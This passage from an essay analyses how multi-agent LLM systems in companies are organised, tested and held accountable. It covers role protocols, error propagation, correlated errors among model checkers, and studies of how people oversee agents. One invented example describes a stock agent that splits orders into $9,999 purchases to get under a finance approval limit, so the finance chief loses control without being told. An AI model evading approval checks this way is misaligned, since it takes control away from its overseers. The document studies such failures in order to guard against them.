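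The example identifies a real weakness, which is that no agent in the chain checks whether the specification matches what the user meant. They only check the work against the specification. Qian and colleagues had already observed that ChatDev's agents struggle when the requirements are unclear. In an actual experiment, the agents in the forecasting chain made a similar mistake when they treated weak evidence as sound.

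But a single agent with no job title could misread the same vague request and build the same unwanted feature. The roles make things worse mainly by adding what look like independent checks. People with long memories don't always object either. Two of the teams at Pratt & Whitney followed a requirements document that omitted important loads, and saw no reason to ask about them.

The claim about lost information is also too strong. A model computes its internal state from the text it reads, so if two agents use the same model and the first passes on everything it has read and written, the second can rebuild most of what the first had worked out. ChatDev loses information because its designers chose to pass on only the solutions. They did this because long texts can overwhelm a model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models make worse use of very long inputs. A designer still has to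 decide what each agent should read.

Their article reports no experiment, and its examples of agents going wrong are invented, so it can't show how often such failures happen or whether their proposed alternative would prevent them.

Xian and colleagues take a milder position in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. They would adapt ideas from human organisations to agents instead of abandoning them. In medicine, for example, some designers divide agents by specialty, as a hospital does, and others by the steps of a standard workflow. Xian and colleagues think that dividing agents by specialty helps a system choose the right expertise for a case, while dividing them by workflow step makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce because the work follows a predictable path.

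### Where human-like roles help people

Wang and colleagues concede that human-like roles are useful where agents interact with people, because companies need structures that people can interpret and hold to account. They object only to using the same structure for the agents' internal work.

If agents must write a requirements document in the usual form before anyone writes code, a person can correct their mistakes, and there is a record of who approved what. Suppose the head of marketing at a shop asks for a better loyalty scheme, and an agent invents a paid membership that nobody discussed. The head of marketing can read the document, strike out the membership and sign the rest. The document would be just as useful if the agent that wrote it had no job title and also wrote the code.

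This fits Wang and colleagues' advice to separate what people see from how the agents work. Their own alternative is harder to reconcile with it. They would remove most boundaries within the code and guide agents with signals stored in the program's files, a form of stigmergy. Human engineers would answer for the settings that control those signals, such as how quickly a warning fades. Wang and colleagues accept that line-by-line code review would then be impossible. An engineer could explain why they chose a setting, but probably not why it led an agent to charge a particular customer twice.

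### An agent called "manager" and a manager who can answer

Wang and colleagues also suggest that people can trace accountability through the simulated roles, for example by auditing the "AI developer's" changes to the code. An investigator can use the role labels to decide which step to examine, but the record of that step identifies an agent, and somebody still has to find the person accountable for that agent.

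Seymour Cash's title came with the authority to set targets and refuse requests, which is more than many human supervisors have. The agent also gave an account of its conduct, in a way, when it apologised for its "initial overreach" over the onions. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that the actor can face consequences. Anthropic could rewrite the agent's instructions, and did, which was useful but closer to repairing equipment than to disciplining a manager.

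Replacing an agent is not equivalent to dismissing an employee as a form of accountability, because an agent has no salary or reputation to lose and a customer with a complaint can't recover money from it. The two may be equivalent for performance, since both remove the source of the errors. But someone at the company chose the agent, set its powers and decided how closely to watch it, and replacing the agent leaves those choices unexamined. Xian and colleagues observe that such design choices affect who is legally liable for a failure, and that people often pay less attention to liability at first than to performance.

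Anthropic's account doesn't name one person who had to answer for the shop's decisions, which is reasonable for a small office experiment. It does describe one human control. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to ask a person before it bought anything. This was a real separation of duties, because the person could refuse and didn't share the model's blind spots. Refunds and store credits, by contrast, went to the chief executive agent for approval.

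## Two experiments that change agents' roles and the accountable agent

The designers of MetaGPT and ChatDev fixed every agent's role in advance, so their tests can't show how agents would do if they chose their own roles. Victoria Dochkina tested this in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Huan Chen and colleagues labelled one agent in a team "accountable", then moved the label to another agent and checked whether the team's answers changed. Both experiments measured how good the answers were, but neither involved a person who was accountable for them.

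### Four ways to decide who does what

Dochkina gave each team of agents a written task and varied the team's protocol, meaning the rules for how agents get their roles and what they can see before they start work.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What an agent sees first |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator** | One agent studies the task and assigns a role to each of the others | Its assignment |
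| **Sequential** | Agents take turns in a fixed order, and each picks its own role | The finished work of every agent before it |
| **Broadcast** | All agents announce the roles they intend to take, then decide | The other agents' intentions |
| **Shared** | All agents choose at the same time | A record of roles from earlier tasks |

The Sequential protocol works like a sports draft, in which each team picks knowing all the earlier picks. The designer fixes only the order, and an agent can sit out the task if it has nothing to add.

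A separate AI model judged each solution. It gave between 1 and 4 marks each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the quality score was the total divided by 16:

$$Q = \frac{s_{\text{acc}} + s_{\text{comp}} + s_{\text{coh}} + s_{\text{act}}}{16}$$

Even a solution with the lowest mark on everything therefore scores 0.25.

In a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, the fixed-order protocol scored 0.724 and the coordinator 0.640. The two protocols that gave agents the most freedom did much worse, at 0.510 for Broadcast and 0.503 for Shared. When agents all chose at once, they often duplicated roles because they couldn't see each other's choices. Announcing their intentions first hardly helped, perhaps because they could still change their plans.

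Dochkina then compared the two better protocols using 16 agents, stronger models and 120 tasks per model. These tasks covered at least three fields and had several phases.

| Model | Fixed order, own roles | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| **DeepSeek v3.2** | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| **GLM-5** | 0.800 | 0.713 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this is the difference between 14 marks out of 16 and just over 12. The gap was similar for all three models and too consistent to be chance.

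### Free roles or a view of finished work

The article's title credits the gain to dropping hierarchy and roles, but the fixed-order protocol also lets agents see each other's finished work, which the coordinator's agents can't do because they all work at the same time.

This matters when the task contains a hidden dependency. One task was to plan a company's move to a network that doesn't automatically trust any user or device. Suppose one agent designs the new login checks and decides that warehouse staff will need company phones. In the fixed-order protocol, a later agent drawing up the budget can read this and include the phones. Under the coordinator, the budget will include them only if the coordinator foresaw the need. The fixed order only helps agents that come later, though, so a budget agent that went first wouldn't know about the phones either.

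In a separate comparison that comes closer to testing free roles alone, Dochkina had teams of eight agents either organise themselves or work in fixed roles. Free roles scored slightly higher than fixed roles with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.594 against 0.574) but lower with GLM-5 (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that only models above a certain level of capability benefit from organising themselves, because agents have to judge their own competence and follow the protocol precisely. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that more elaborate team structures brought no benefit when the underlying model was too weak.

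GLM-5 doesn't fit this explanation well. It did worse with free roles in the small comparison, yet it gained 12% from the fixed-order protocol, in which agents also choose their roles. Something else in that protocol must have helped it, most likely that agents can see finished work. Testing a team that works in a fixed order with assigned roles would settle this, but the article doesn't report such a test.

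### How much weight the scores can bear

No human checked the AI judge's marks. Dochkina acknowledges that AI judges can be biased, for example towards long answers. If agents that build on each other's work write longer solutions, this bias would favour the fixed-order protocol. Dochkina also generated the tasks instead of taking them from a real company's work.

The results for teams of 32 agents with fixed roles are another reason for caution. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, scored only 0.689. Dochkina's explanation is that strong models do better with more freedom. But DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.978 in the same fixed roles, so either a strong model can do very well without that freedom or the scores depend partly on something other than quality.

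The abstract gives the experiment's size as 25,000 tasks, but the article's table of its three series adds up to about 20,810. Elsewhere Dochkina describes more than 25,000 runs of 20,810 configurations, which may explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy hardly affects the main comparison, which used a small part of the total.

The bigger limitation for a company is that the experiment mirrored no human structure. The coordinator was an AI agent, the roles it assigned matched nobody's job, and the agents had no human owners. The result is therefore evidence about how agents should organise among themselves, and a company could use either protocol in a mirrored or a cross-cutting design. For example, sixteen agents that choose their own roles still form a mirrored design if all their work falls under the head of payments.

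But letting agents choose their own roles could make that boundary harder to keep. An agent working for the head of payments might decide that the task needs a legal reviewer and take on that role, which puts it in someone else's area. A company could not list the possible roles in advance and give each an owner, because teams of eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names during the experiment. It would have to assign an owner to the task or to the agents, and limit what the agents can do whatever they call themselves. Dochkina proposes rules for what humans should control, but didn't test them.

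### When a team does better than one agent

Dochkina compared teams only with other teams. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) also compared teams with a single agent, and found that dividing the work often made the results worse.

The experiment compared five designs. A single agent does all the work alone. In an independent team, agents work in parallel without talking to each other, and a final step combines their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator agent assigns the work and combines the results. In a decentralised team, agents discuss the task until they agree. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and some discussion between agents. All the designs had the same tools and the same limit on the total amount of text their agents could read and write, so each agent in a team could use less text than an agent working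 alone.

The table shows the share of tasks that each design completed on five of the six benchmarks, averaged over models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some figures for independent teams come from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| **Web research** | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
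| **Office tasks** | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| **Repairing software** | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| **Planning in Minecraft** | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, centralised teams scored 0.28, compared with 0.34 for the single agent. Hybrid teams took about 44 turns per task, while the single agent took 7, and the extra turns brought little benefit.

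The traces help explain the two extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news about regulation, another a company's filings and a third its operations, mostly without needing each other's results. The Minecraft tasks required making an object from a recipe. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. Centralised teams split this into finding the recipe, checking the materials and making the object, although the recipe took an instant to find and every agent could already see the materials. They then spent much of their budget on messages. A company with a larger budget might lose less by dividing such a task, but it would still have little reason to do so.

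These results fit Thompson's advice to find out how tasks depend on each other before dividing the work. The financial tasks are nearly modular, while the Minecraft tasks are not. A company that gives each department its own agent divides the work along department boundaries, but the task may not divide well there.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model that picked the best design for 87% of the configurations they had held back. Those configurations came from the same benchmarks, so the figure doesn't show how well the model would do on a company's own tasks. Their most robust finding is that extra agents tend to help less when a single agent already does well. They put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, although decentralised teams still gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was 63%.

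The newest models in the study date from 2025. Later models complete more tasks on their own, so if the threshold holds, teams should help with fewer of the tasks in the table. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for a general audience, concludes instead that better models will speed up the move to multi-agent systems, as long as designers choose the right structure. Both could be true if companies start giving agents much harder work.

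The study's finding that centralised teams did best on financial analysis is compatible with Dochkina's result, because the two coordinators have different jobs. Dochkina's assigns roles once, at the start, and doesn't check the work afterwards. The coordinator in Kim and colleagues' centralised teams exchanges messages with the other agents over several rounds and checks their results before combining them. Dochkina's result is a reason to doubt coordinators that only plan, but it shows little about those that also review.

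### How mistakes spread through a team

In their summary, Kim and Liu emphasise that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. They describe the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and suggest that the coordinator catches mistakes before they reach it. The full article gives 7.8 for decentralised and 5.1 for hybrid teams.

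These numbers don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues also report a much simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

They put this at only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, the single agent failed at 53% of tasks and independent teams at 63%, a ratio of 1.2. A failure rate of 53% could not increase seventeenfold, because it would exceed 100%.

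The larger numbers in the article are estimates, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is hard to see how this applies to independent teams, because their agents don't coordinate and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them. The amplification figures on their own also didn't predict how well the different designs performed. An agent that reviews the others' work plausibly catches mistakes, but a simpler count of omissions is better evidence for this. Single agents left out a fact they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the benchmark or model, while centralised teams did so in 8%.

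In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how mistakes spread more directly, by planting false statements and tracking their effects. They tested six team structures and three Qwen models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. When every agent read a false statement in the task description, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the false statement, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

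Teams evidently coped fairly well with one misinformed agent but had much more trouble when no agent had the correct information. Team structure also made some difference. In one model's results, the smallest drop was from 34% to 28%, for a team whose agents revised their work after feedback. The same model's mesh, in which agents exchange messages across the team, dropped from 38% to 8%.

For a company, this makes the owner of shared information at least as important as the owner of any one agent. If the shop's returns policy is wrong, every department's agent will follow it, so someone has to be accountable for the policy itself.

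### The RACI chart and its use as a label

Companies often record who is answerable for what in a RACI chart, which lists activities and the people involved in them. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) explains that one or more responsible people do the work, while a single accountable person has "yes or no authority" over the activity. The other two letters stand for people who are consulted beforehand and people who are informed.

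Suppose the shop wants to extend its returns period. An analyst drafts the new policy and is responsible. The head of eligibility approves or rejects it and is accountable. The head of payment is consulted about the cost, and the staff who deal with customers are informed. The head of eligibility might not write any of the policy but still has to defend it if it loses money.

Chen and colleagues built a system in which each agent carries one of these four labels. A team can have one accountable agent or none. The system keeps the labels separate from the protocol that combines the agents' work, so the researchers could change either one without changing the other.

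For the main test, they made three versions of the same team, with the same roles and the same model behind each role. In one version the chair was accountable, in another the critic was, and in the third nobody was. The chair ran on GLM-5.2 and the critic on a DeepSeek model. Each version worked under four protocols:

- **Voting:** the agents answer separately and the team picks the winning answer by vote.
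- **Debate:** the agents criticise each other's answers and revise their own.
- **Mixture-of-Agents:** several agents propose answers and the coordinator, here always the chair, combines them.
- **Blender:** the system ranks the proposed answers, and the accountable agent combines them into the final one. If nobody is accountable, the first agent in the team does this.

The label affects who does what only in Blender, so Chen and colleagues predicted that moving it would change results in Blender but not in Mixture-of-Agents.

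### What happened when the label moved

The researchers tested voting and debate on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the other two protocols on HotpotQA. A HotpotQA score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. Each figure is the average of three repeats of ten questions.

| Protocol | Chair accountable | Critic accountable | Nobody accountable |
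|---|---|---|---|
| **Voting** | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| **Debate** | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| **Mixture-of-Agents** | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| **Blender** | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Voting and debate don't use the label, so the three versions of the team are identical and any difference between them is noise. Chen and colleagues measured that noise by comparing the versions. Their averages over three repeats were close, but within a single run the versions differed by 0.17 on average, or nearly two questions out of ten.

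In Blender, moving the label from the chair to the critic raised the score by 0.08, and the critic's version scored higher in all three repeats. This is weak evidence on its own, because all three repeats would favor the same version about a quarter of the time even if the label made no difference. Scores in Mixture-of-Agents, where the label also made no difference to the work, varied by as much as 0.08 between versions, but the order of the versions kept changing between repeats, unlike in Blender. Another set of Blender runs on HotpotQA produced a larger gap in the same direction, 0.48 against 0.34, which makes a real effect more likely.

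Chen and colleagues also expected the team to do better when the accountable agent ran on the stronger model. They measured strength by having each model answer alone, and compared the results on arithmetic, HotpotQA and a set of programming tasks. The prediction held for one of the three sets in the first repeat, all three in the second and one in the third. The results also changed when they assigned other models to the roles. On HotpotQA, the critic's model scored 0.50 alone and the chair's 0.53, yet the team did better when the critic wrote the answer. Answering questions and combining other agents' answers may be different skills.

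Either model working alone also beat the Blender team, whichever agent was accountable. A company that wanted the best answers to these questions would therefore have done better to use either model alone than to change which agent in the team was accountable.

The same caution applies to a broader claim in the article. Chen and colleagues compared teams modelled on three kinds of human organisation, including the ministries of Tang-dynasty China. When the teams used the same protocol, scores differed by up to 0.20 between organisations, which they present as direct evidence that the choice of organisation matters. But a difference of 0.20 is two questions out of ten, apparently in a single run, and teams that were identical in practice had differed by almost as much.

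Chen and colleagues sensibly explain that moving the label mattered in the Blender experiment because it changed which model wrote the final answer. In a RACI chart, though, a responsible person writes the answer, and the accountable person approves or rejects it. The experiment therefore tested which model should do the last piece of work. If the label had been "final writer", the results would have been the same and nobody would have connected them with accountability.

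### Whether a person could answer for the result

Dochkina kept logs of the runs, and Chen and colleagues' agents posted every message to a shared board, but neither record links the agents' actions to an accountable person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks included no human approval.

The label also leaves out the account, the questions and the judgement that Cranefield and Oren, much like Bovens, consider essential to accountability. Blender's run ends when the accountable agent finishes its answer, so none of these follow.

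An agent could at least give an account and answer questions. In a hypothetical example from Cranefield and Oren, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake because of an obstacle that wasn't on its map. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot replies that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, so the operator changes the rule and tells the mapping drones to postpone their maintenance and fly more often. A few days later, several drones break down. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator failed to ask a technician about the risk. The robot's account is useful because it leads to a better rule, but the operator has to answer for the bad decision.

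Programmers who work with AI agents seem to make much the same distinction. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied what four early adopters wrote about their work in 2025, then surveyed developers in 2026. By the time of the survey, agents were doing much more of the work, but accountability still rested firmly with humans.

The harder problem is whether the accountable person can understand what the agents did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, a system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and displays each step. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company used it for several tasks. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts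 gave the wrong answer, even though the participants could follow the agent's steps and intervene.

The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants used it to check finished work. They found errors faster than with the old display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

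These were small studies, and better tools may help. In *XAgen* (2025), eight people used a tool that displays a multi-agent system's log in a simpler form and marks likely errors, and they found it easier to trace failures to particular agents or steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reports that people need considerable effort to find the agent and the step responsible for a failure, and explores whether AI models could do it for them. If they can, the owner could start from the step the model identified, but would still have to judge whether it was the true cause.

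Researchers could combine these methods to test Dochkina's protocols for accountability as well as quality. They could plant a mistake in one agent's work, as Yu and colleagues did, and give the trace to the person who owns the result. The owner would then have to find the mistake, explain it to someone else and correct it.

The fixed-order protocol might do worse on this test than on quality. With 16 agents, the coordinator makes 15 assignments, and an owner can compare each agent's work with what the coordinator asked for. In the fixed-order protocol, each agent can draw on the work of every agent before it, so there are up to 120 links between agents, and the roles are different every time. But the owner can read the contributions in order and look for where the mistake first appears, while the coordinator's agents may contradict each other even if none of them made an obvious error. If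 owners found far fewer mistakes with the fixed-order protocol, a company might reasonably choose the coordinator for refunds or contracts and accept slightly worse answers.

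## Agents deployed department by department in one company

In the experiments on roles and protocols, one designer built the whole team of agents and could change how they worked together. Companies often start differently. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where each business unit automates its own work and the company connects the agents later. The report, written for the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, covers only systems in which one organisation controls all the agents.

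### How a company ends up with a mirrored design

Suppose the human resources (HR) department sets up an agent to process new staff, IT sets up one to open their accounts, and finance sets up one to arrange their pay. Each department knows its own work, pays for its own agent and tests it against its own needs, so every agent has an obvious owner. The result is a mirrored design that nobody compared with the alternatives. It arose because each department had its own budget and its own problem to solve, much as Conway would have predicted.

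A new employee needs all three agents' work, so the company soon has a reason to let the agents message each other directly. By then the departments have drawn the boundaries, and nobody has examined what crosses them. Carmakers modularised prematurely in the same way. Reid and colleagues add that agents in this setting may have to find and negotiate with agents they have no record of, because another unit deployed those agents. Each agent also pursues its department's goals, which can differ from the company's.

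In Tech Brew's *Innumerable AI agents can overwhelm* (2025), Walmart's technology chief, Suresh Kumar, said that building a separate agent for every use soon overwhelms the people who have to use them. Walmart therefore put its dozens of agents under four "super agents", which Fortune (2025) compared to managers who pass tasks to specialists. There is one each for shoppers, store staff, suppliers and advertisers, and software developers, so the new layer is organized by who uses the agents rather than who owns them. Kumar told Tech Brew that Walmart has rules on who can access what and that a person usually still checks the quality of responses, but he didn't say who is accountable for a bad result that several agents produce together.

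### Six ways that connected agents can fail

Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, and they describe six ways connected agents can fail. Their workplace examples are invented. As of July 2025, they had not seen such a failure in a real deployment, though they suspected companies would be reluctant to publicise one.

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and the others build on it. For example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and takes 10,500 units for 105,000. The procurement agent rushes to order materials, the production agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves lorries and warehouses. The head of forecasting could find this weakness by testing the agent alone on charts of varying style and quality. The head of procurement, also working alone, could check whether the procurement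 agent queries an order ten times the usual size. But someone has to introduce the mistake into the connected system and add up the damage in every department to learn how much it would cost.

Tests of a single agent can also reveal some conformity bias. Language models tend to agree with what they read, so one agent's confident error can spread through a group. In a consulting firm's panel of agents, one agent argues for social media campaigns and the rest agree, so the final plan ignores trade shows and business partnerships. An owner can measure how easily an agent gives way by showing it a question along with wrong answers attributed to other agents, and counting how often it abandons the right answer. But the pressure to conform grows with each agent that agrees, so the owner would need to test the whole panel to learn how a real discussion would end.

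Communication failures are harder to find by examining one agent alone, because each agent may be using its words correctly. At an electricity company, the agent managing the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail but can't yet carry a full load. The agent writing public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and causes a worse blackout. Either agent's owner could test whether it asks about ambiguous terms, but would have to know that the other department uses "stable" differently. Someone who reads both agents' messages is much more likely to notice the difference.

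Agents may also fail to anticipate what information other agents have or what they will do, which Reid and colleagues call a deficient theory of mind. For example, a retailer's sales agent correctly spots a craze for old games consoles and forecasts that demand will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders enough consoles for that demand at current prices. The pricing agent, which has the same forecast, raises prices by 250%, and customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. An owner who tested any of these agents alone would see sensible behavior. Reid and colleagues suggest having each agent predict the others' next actions before it acts and comparing the predictions with what happens, which requires all three agents.

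The same is true of mixed motives, where agents have conflicting targets. One agent has to keep products in stock, and another has to minimise the money tied up in unsold goods. The cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, and the finance chief loses control over large purchases without being told. The head of inventory might have discovered the order-splitting by testing the stock agent against a spending limit, but no limit existed until the cash agent introduced one.

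The remaining failure is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models make the same mistake. A bank has five agents that look for fraud in different ways, all adapted from one model. Criminals find wording that the model misreads, and all five agents approve the payments with high confidence. One agent's owner could find the weakness by happening to test such a payment, but wouldn't learn that the other four agents shared it. The bank would have to give all five the same test cases to discover that.

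### Testing the connected system in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, so that failures appear while they do little harm and can be reversed. The company starts with simplified simulations, where real agents act in an artificial environment. It then moves to a realistic but isolated copy of the workplace, and after that to a small pilot with extra human supervision. The last stage is full deployment with continued monitoring. If the results of one stage don't fit those of the previous one, the company should find out why before going on.

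The most useful test they propose for accountability tests the supply chain manager rather than the agents. Testers show the manager the absurd production plans that result from the misread chart, and time how long the manager takes to trace them back to the forecast. If this takes days, the manager can't realistically explain or correct such a failure.

Simulations leave out details such as messy documents and the months over which agents adapt to each other. Agents also respond differently from run to run, so testers have to repeat each simulation many times, and they can still miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs, testers who do a hundred runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, so a rate of 2% with a factor of 3 becomes an estimate of 6% in real use. The factor should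 be larger when testers trust the simulation less, but choosing it still requires judgement.

The pilot's results can also be misleading, because the extra supervisors may fix coordination problems that return once they leave. Even good results can go out of date quickly. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent with a new instruction or tool is in effect a different agent. If ten departments each update their agent once a month, the connected system changes every three days on average. A department head has little reason to repeat everyone's tests after a small change, and may not know which other agents it could affect.

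### The model that departments share

The departments' agents may share another dependency, the model they run on. An organisation chart won't show this, because HR and finance may each use the company's chosen model without dealing with each other over it. Standardising on one model is reasonable, since it makes maintenance easier and behaviour more predictable. But an update can change every department's agent at once, and all the agents share the model's weaknesses.

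This matters most when one department relies on another to catch its mistakes. Suppose one agent checks invoices for fraud, another department's agent checks them again before payment, and each misses a fraudulent invoice with probability $p$. If their misses were independent, both would miss it with probability $p^2$. If the misses have correlation $r$, the probability is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

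The extra term is the covariance of the two misses, which equals their correlation $r$ times $p(1-p)$, the variance of each. With $p = 0.1$, the first agent misses 100 of every 1,000 fraudulent invoices. The second catches 90 of those 100 if the misses are independent ($r = 0$), 45 if $r = 0.5$, and none if the agents always fail together ($r = 1$). Both agents therefore miss 1%, 5.5% or 10% of fraudulent invoices, respectively.

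Researchers have measured such correlations by having models judge answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared the models' mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The last column of the table applies the formula to two checkers that each miss 10% of faults.

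| Models compared | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| **A leading model and a small downloadable one** (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| **Five small downloadable models, each with two sets of instructions** (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| **Nine models from seven families** (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| **GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5** (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

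The percentages are only illustrative, because judging answers differs from checking invoices and correlations vary with the task. But the formula fits the leading models quite well. They were wrong about 8% of the time. At that error rate, the formula predicts that two of them would err together about 7.4 times as often as two independent judges would, and Hossain and colleagues measured 7.7 times.

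The results also suggest that buying models from different companies may not help much. Among leading models, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models alone. Errors were much more independent when a leading model was paired with a small one, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A vote among all the leading and small models was correct 91.5% of the time, while a vote among just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was correct 93.3% of the time.

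The difficulty of the questions, measured by how much people disagreed about each one, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli estimated this by simulating judges who voted independently, with error rates that depended on that disagreement. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. However, Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the 51 may be reasonable minority readings.

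A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For $n$ judges it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For Kohli's nine judges, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6.

Models that fail on the same question often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Those correlations are based on the sizes of the errors, so they don't fit the formula, which uses only whether each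 model was right or wrong.

Each checker may miss more than the assumed 10% of faults. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code that other models had written, half of which was wrong. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs, and the other three rejected about half of the correct ones. If each of two checkers misses 80% of faults, both miss 64% when their errors are independent and 72% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A company with checkers this poor should improve their quality before trying to make them more independent.

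*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides modest support for mixing models. Song compared pairs of reviews on 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 57%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, which may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also had to discard one set of reviews of doubtful origin, and the remaining records for the original model are incomplete.

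A different kind of check is safer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends human review and fixed rules alongside models from different backgrounds. A simple program that compares each invoice with the original order can't repeat a model's misreading of a sentence. Similarly, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an agent reviewing code without a separate specification can only check the code against itself. The Gradient Institute also advises treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar case as a possible warning sign. This is sensible, but it won't be popular with managers who bought several agents because they find agreement reassuring.

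### Who answers when every agent met its specification

The retailer with a warehouse full of consoles has lost a lot of money, but its sales forecast was reasonable, its inventory agent ordered enough stock to meet the forecast, and its pricing agent raised the margin as instructed. Reid and colleagues stress that agents are not accountable for their actions, so the agents can't answer for the loss. The company can leave the matter to the three department heads or appoint one owner for the whole process.

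BNY, a large American bank, comes close to deploying agents department by department. Microsoft, whose software the bank uses, reports that BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees", each with a login, an employee number and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. A digital employee can consist of several agents, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), so its supervisor is also responsible for the connections between them. HR Grapevine's *BNY Mellon gives agentic AI 'staff' logins & human managers* (2025) adds that the bank places each copy of a digital employee in one team, so that none has broad access to the company's information.

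One digital employee repairs faulty addresses on international payments. It works out, for instance, whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Australia, and submits the correction for a person to review. Microsoft reports that a check that used to take five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds, and that open investigations into payments fell by nearly 80%. BNY kept the task narrow to make the agent easier to audit. Reviewers do reject some corrections, although Microsoft attributes some of these rejections to the reviewers' old habits rather than to errors.

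This arrangement does well on accountability for a single task. A supervisor can explain the correction, a reviewer can stop it, and the login links each action to a particular digital employee. But Microsoft is describing its own customer, and its figures cover individual tasks, not cases where two digital employees with different supervisors each do as instructed and the combined result is harmful. BNY's internal AI platform can run models from different makers, so BNY could at least vary the models behind agents that check each other.

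If only the department heads are accountable, the retailer's board might find nobody at fault, as the director did in the refund example. It could instead hold the three heads jointly responsible, which would give them a reason to test their agents together next time. However, each head controls only one agent, and the head of sales could fairly object to being punished for a price someone else set.

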